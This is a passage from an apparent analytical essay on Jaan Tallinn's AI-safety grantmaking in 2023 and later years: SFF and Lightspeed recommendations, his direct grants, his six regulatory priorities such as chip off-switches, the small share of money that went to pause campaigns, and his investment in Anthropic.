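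Lightspeed had a similar problem even though Lightcone did not apply. Lightspeed recommended $197,659 for the LTFF while Habryka was one of that fund's managers, and he has said that he evaluated applications in the round. It is unclear whether he took part in the decision on the LTFF.

The FTX settlement tied Lightcone even closer to Tallinn. He and SFC provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, partly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would pay only half of what SFF later recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million in total. This affected the 2025 round, for which SFF lists $661,000 for Lightcone and a matching pledge of up to $650,000. Lightcone expected at most $325,000 from the pledge.

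In 2026 SFF recommended $178,000 from Tallinn, with a further $493,000 listed separately. In the same round, Lightcone received $3,011,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had earlier refused any more recommendations to fund Lightcone.

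## What did Tallinn fund directly, and did the year's money follow his priorities?

Tallinn's largest grant of 2023 is missing from both SFF's and Lightspeed's lists. A reader of his overview, which he posted as jaan, sorted the year's grants by size. The ten largest add up to $14.0 million, about a third of his endpoint grants.

| Recipient | Amount | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $2,800,000 | Not in SFF's or Lightspeed's tables |
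| Alignment Research Center, evaluations team | $1,846,000 | SFF, first round |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,733,000 | SFF, first round |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,327,000 | SFF, first round |
| Manifold Markets | $1,241,000 | SFF, first round |
| ALLFED | $1,159,000 | SFF, first round |
| Carnegie Mellon University, Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | $1,000,000 | Not in SFF's or Lightspeed's tables |
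| MIT, Tegmark group | $1,000,000 | Tallinn's own decision |
| Meridian Prime | $1,000,000 | Not in SFF's or Lightspeed's tables |
| Center for AI Safety | $909,000 | SFF, second round, and Lightspeed |

Tallinn presumably decided on the three unlisted grants himself. Together with the MIT grant, they total $5.8 million, or 13% of the year's endpoint grants.

### The direct grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation pays for research on making advanced AI systems better at cooperating. According to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*, it started with a $15 million grant from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, so it was unusually well funded even before Tallinn's gift. The Carnegie Mellon lab, judging by its name, studies the theory of the same subject.

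Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the MIT group, co-founded FLI with Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund notes that Tallinn made this grant before its second round finished. The Recommenders settled on $223,000 for the group, less than a quarter of Tallinn's grant.

It is harder to tell what Tallinn's grant to Meridian Prime was for. Charity Navigator's *Meridian Prime Inc* describes the organization's mission broadly, as providing "organizational capacity, strategic advice, and collaboration services", and Tallinn listed his grant only as general support. The money was probably for the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in late 2023 to pay for safety research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Tallinn as a backer and the Meridian Institute as the fund's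 first manager. Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime* also lists $1 million from a Schmidt family fund to Meridian Prime, marked for the AI Safety Fund.

If that is right, two of the four direct grants went to organisations that pass money on, since the Cooperative AI Foundation also makes grants. As with his 2021 gifts to grantmakers, these two grants arguably do not belong in the total. Without them, his 2023 endpoint grants would fall from $43.2 million to $39.4 million, still 1.66 times his commitment.

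Tallinn had a formal role at another of the ten recipients, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a conference biography from that December, lists him as a board member. CAIS and its Action Fund received about $1.5 million from him in 2023. SFF's and Lightspeed's evaluators had recommended $1.35 million of that, so most of the funding was not his decision alone, although he did decide how much money each SFF Recommender could direct.

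For 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a separate group of Tallinn's grants under an "Initiative Committee", without saying who sits on it. These grants total about $16.6 million, nearly a third of his giving that year. The largest was $4 million to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

### Why recommendations and payments differ

Eight first-round recommendations exceeded $1 million, and four of them appear in Tallinn's top ten at exactly the recommended amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $3,247,000 for the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, but the grant on Tallinn's list is $1,401,000 smaller. FAR AI's two grants ($2,028,000 and $1,063,000) and Redwood Research's $1,098,000 are not on the list, although each is larger than the tenth grant listed.

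The smaller FAR AI grant may be missing only because of how Tallinn lists his grants. FAR AI had already received $380,000 of it as a Speculation Grant. If he listed that advance and the remaining $683,000 separately, neither would reach the top ten. This doesn't explain the absence of FAR AI's larger grant, which had an advance of only $170,000, or of the grants to Redwood and the evaluations team, which had no advances.

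Late payment is a poor explanation too, because the recommendations were public by the end of April 2023, more than a year before Tallinn reported his results. He also seems to count grants in the year he decides on them. A single second instalment in 2023 can't account for the evaluations team's missing $1,401,000 either, because a payment that large would have ranked fourth.

The likeliest explanation is that FLI, the round's other Funder, paid the difference. The totals support this. Suppose Tallinn had paid for all of the following:

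- the whole first round, $20.74 million
- the second round and Lightspeed without FLI's share, $19.74 million
- the three unlisted grants, $4.8 million

Tallinn would have spent $45.3 million, $2.1 million more than he reported. If FLI covered Redwood, FAR AI's larger grant and the rest of the evaluations team's money, his total falls to about $40.8 million. The remaining $2.4 million or so of his reported spending could then have gone to smaller direct grants.

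SFF's current list of past grants is some evidence against this, since it names Tallinn as the only source for every first-round grant, including the full $3,247,000. But the list omits the $460,000 for PIBBSS and doesn't credit FLI in a round that it helped to fund, so it is not very reliable on this point. SFF had also warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons. That could explain Redwood's absence, but it fits the evaluations team less well, since the team did receive more than half of its recommended sum from Tallinn.

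### Tallinn's six priorities

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited applications for its second round of 2023, it linked to a statement of priorities from each Funder. Tallinn later went through his list with the physicist Steve Hsu on Manifold, a podcast unrelated to Manifold Markets. They recorded the interview in about April 2024, so applicants in 2023 may have read a different version. Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, the notes for that episode, describes the list as his top priorities for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. All six are rules or controls:

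- Data-centre certification would restrict the training of the most advanced AI to data centres that meet certain conditions, ideally including limits built into the hardware.
- Speed limits would cap how fast an AI can run. Tallinn thinks AIs could become a million times faster than humans, who would be like plants in comparison.
- Liability laws would push responsibility for an accident back to wherever the problem is easiest to fix.
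- Labelling requirements would stop people from mistaking AI output for human work. He considers this the easiest of the six.
- Veto committees were, he said, a more complicated idea about governance, and he did not explain them to Hsu. The name suggests a body with the power to block dangerous projects.
- Global off-switches would let people shut AI systems down if things went badly wrong.

Tallinn described one way to build an off-switch for AI chips. A secure part of each chip could require a steady supply of digitally signed tokens and turn off the rest of the chip if they stopped arriving. Biologists sometimes use a similar safeguard, engineering an organism to depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature so that it dies if it escapes.

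A critic later told Tallinn that the list would put little pressure on AI companies. The critic argued that labels would inform the public without stopping anyone, and that companies had repeatedly restructured, ignored or overruled boards meant to be independent. To the critic, the technical controls seemed complicated and mostly untested, and companies might accept them only until they became inconvenient. The critic suggested helping local residents block new data centres instead.

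Tallinn replied that his priorities page was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and that he had passed the criticism on to the people drafting one. The criticism is strong against veto committees but weaker against off-switches, because a chip that needs outside permission to run does not depend on its owner's goodwill, although somebody would still have to make companies use such chips.

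### Where the money went

The next table sorts all the 2023 recommendations from SFF and Lightspeed, and the four direct grants, by type of work. It includes FLI's money and uses the recommended amounts, so its total is $44.9 million, slightly more than Tallinn gave. Many of Lightspeed's small grants are described only by a short title, so the division into categories is approximate.

| Type of work | Amount | Share | Examples |
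|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and other technical research | $17.1M | 38% | FAR AI, Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Support for the field, such as offices, training and re-granting | $7.7M | 17% | Lightcone, SERI MATS |
| Governance research and policy | $6.0M | 13% | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Evaluations of AI models | $4.7M | 10% | Alignment Research Center's team, Apollo Research |
| Campaigning, lobbying and litigation | $1.2M | 3% | CAIS Action Fund |
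| Work outside AI, or purpose unclear | $8.2M | 18% | Manifold Markets, ALLFED |

Technical research received by far the most money, though it is not among Tallinn's six priorities. Governance work is closer to them, but its total includes all four of FLI's second-round grants, so at most $4.4 million of that money came from Tallinn. He gave almost as much, $3.8 million, to cooperative AI through two direct grants.

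Evaluations also count partly toward his priorities, because nobody can certify or veto an AI system without a way to test it. Tallinn told Hsu that critics regard evaluations as a tool for "safety washing", but that he still thought it better to have them. Counting evaluations, governance and campaigning, about a quarter of the money plausibly served his priorities. This estimate is generous because much of the governance work had no stated connection to any of the six priorities.

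Very little went to hardware controls. The grant that came closest was Lightspeed's $41,000 for Amodo Design. Tallinn gave the company $1,094,000 a year later, in SFF's round for safety mechanisms in chips.

### Why so little went to slowing AI down

Tallinn's wish to slow AI development was already public in 2023. In March, FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and by May 2024 he was calling a slowdown the top priority. Yet SFF's first round contained no grants for campaigning, and the rest of the year brought only six for campaigning, lobbying or litigation:

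| Recipient, as SFF lists it | Amount |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $600,000 |
| Schnabel AI Safety Litigation | $404,200 |
| Campaign for Responsible AI | $250,000 |
| Elmore AI Moratorium Movement | $88,900 |
| Colbourn AGI Moratorium | $30,000 |
| PauseAI | $20,000 |

These add up to $1.39 million, or 3% of Tallinn's endpoint grants. The total is higher than in the previous table because the Action Fund kept a $600,000 Speculation Grant after the evaluators recommended only $420,000. The three recipients whose names refer to a pause or moratorium received $138,900 in total. One of them, PauseAI, campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development and received less than the Earth Law Center.

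The evaluators were free to depart from Tallinn's priorities, which must explain part of the gap. It can't explain the whole gap, because he could change the final amounts or make grants of his own. He used that freedom to fund academic research and, probably, a safety fund backed by AI companies. None of his four known direct grants went to a campaign.

Campaigners may also have had trouble applying, because SFF accepted only charities in its first round. All the grants in the table except the Action Fund's came from Lightspeed, which did not require applicants to be charities.

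The field was also very young. PauseAI began only in 2023, and even a keen donor would have found few established groups to support. Neither SFF nor Lightspeed published its rejected applications, so the number of applicants is unknown. When Lightspeed received more money, the evaluators raised the litigation grant from $220,200 to $404,200 and Elmore's from $69,900 to $88,900, but gave nothing extra to the other three groups. Those groups may have already received all they asked for, or the evaluators may have doubted that more money would help.

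Some evaluators may have feared that campaigns would backfire. Tallinn says that "sign uncertainty", not knowing whether a project will do good or harm, comes up repeatedly in SFF's debates. In May 2024 he said that projects one can confidently expect to do more good than harm are surprisingly rare.

The best explanation for his own direct grants is probably that he had not yet changed his strategy. He told Hsu in the spring of 2024 that he was still moving from safety research, which he had supported for more than a decade, towards "more direct action", including backing new technical approaches and efforts to pass legislation. He had come to see safety research as a "double-edged sword" because AI companies quickly use its findings to make their systems more capable.

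His later grants fit this account. In 2024 SFF recommended $1,621,000 for the CAIS Action Fund, and the Initiative Committee added $1 million. In 2026 SFF listed $1,017,000 from Tallinn for PauseAI Global, about 50 times PauseAI's 2023 grant. That grant was about 3% of his money in the round, the same share as all six grants combined in 2023.

### His stake in Anthropic

Tallinn also has a financial interest in the AI race he wants to slow, because his Anthropic shares gain value as the company succeeds. He told Hsu that he invests in AI companies to have a voice in them and to take the place of investors who do not care about the danger. He said he always remains a small investor to avoid speeding the companies up. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an interview from around the time of the FLI letter, reports that he had invested in nearly 180 start-ups, about half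 a dozen of them working on fundamental AI research.

The argument about having a voice looks weak in Anthropic's case. Hsu asked whether Tallinn visits the company and tells its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop. Tallinn said he does not try, because it would not work. His claim to be only a small investor is also hard to reconcile with his having led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021.

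Tallinn's better argument is that, without him, Anthropic would have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms for the company. He allows that early backing from investors worried about AI may have helped it recruit, though he is unsure. The critic who objected to his priorities also thought that investing signals approval and makes it harder to criticise a company in public. Tallinn agreed that the signal was a real concern and said it had given him pause at the time. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

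Some of his grants also went to organisations with links to Anthropic. In 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation named Amodei as one of five prospective trustees, and Anthropic helped finance the AI Safety Fund. These links show how closely his investments and philanthropy overlap, but neither is evidence that his grants served the company.

The strongest case for the investment is that it funds his giving and returns the most when AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs money. This works only if he can sell his shares in time. Tallinn has acknowledged that start-up shares are hard to sell, and that investing first and donating later "does not work too well" if transformative AI arrives very soon.
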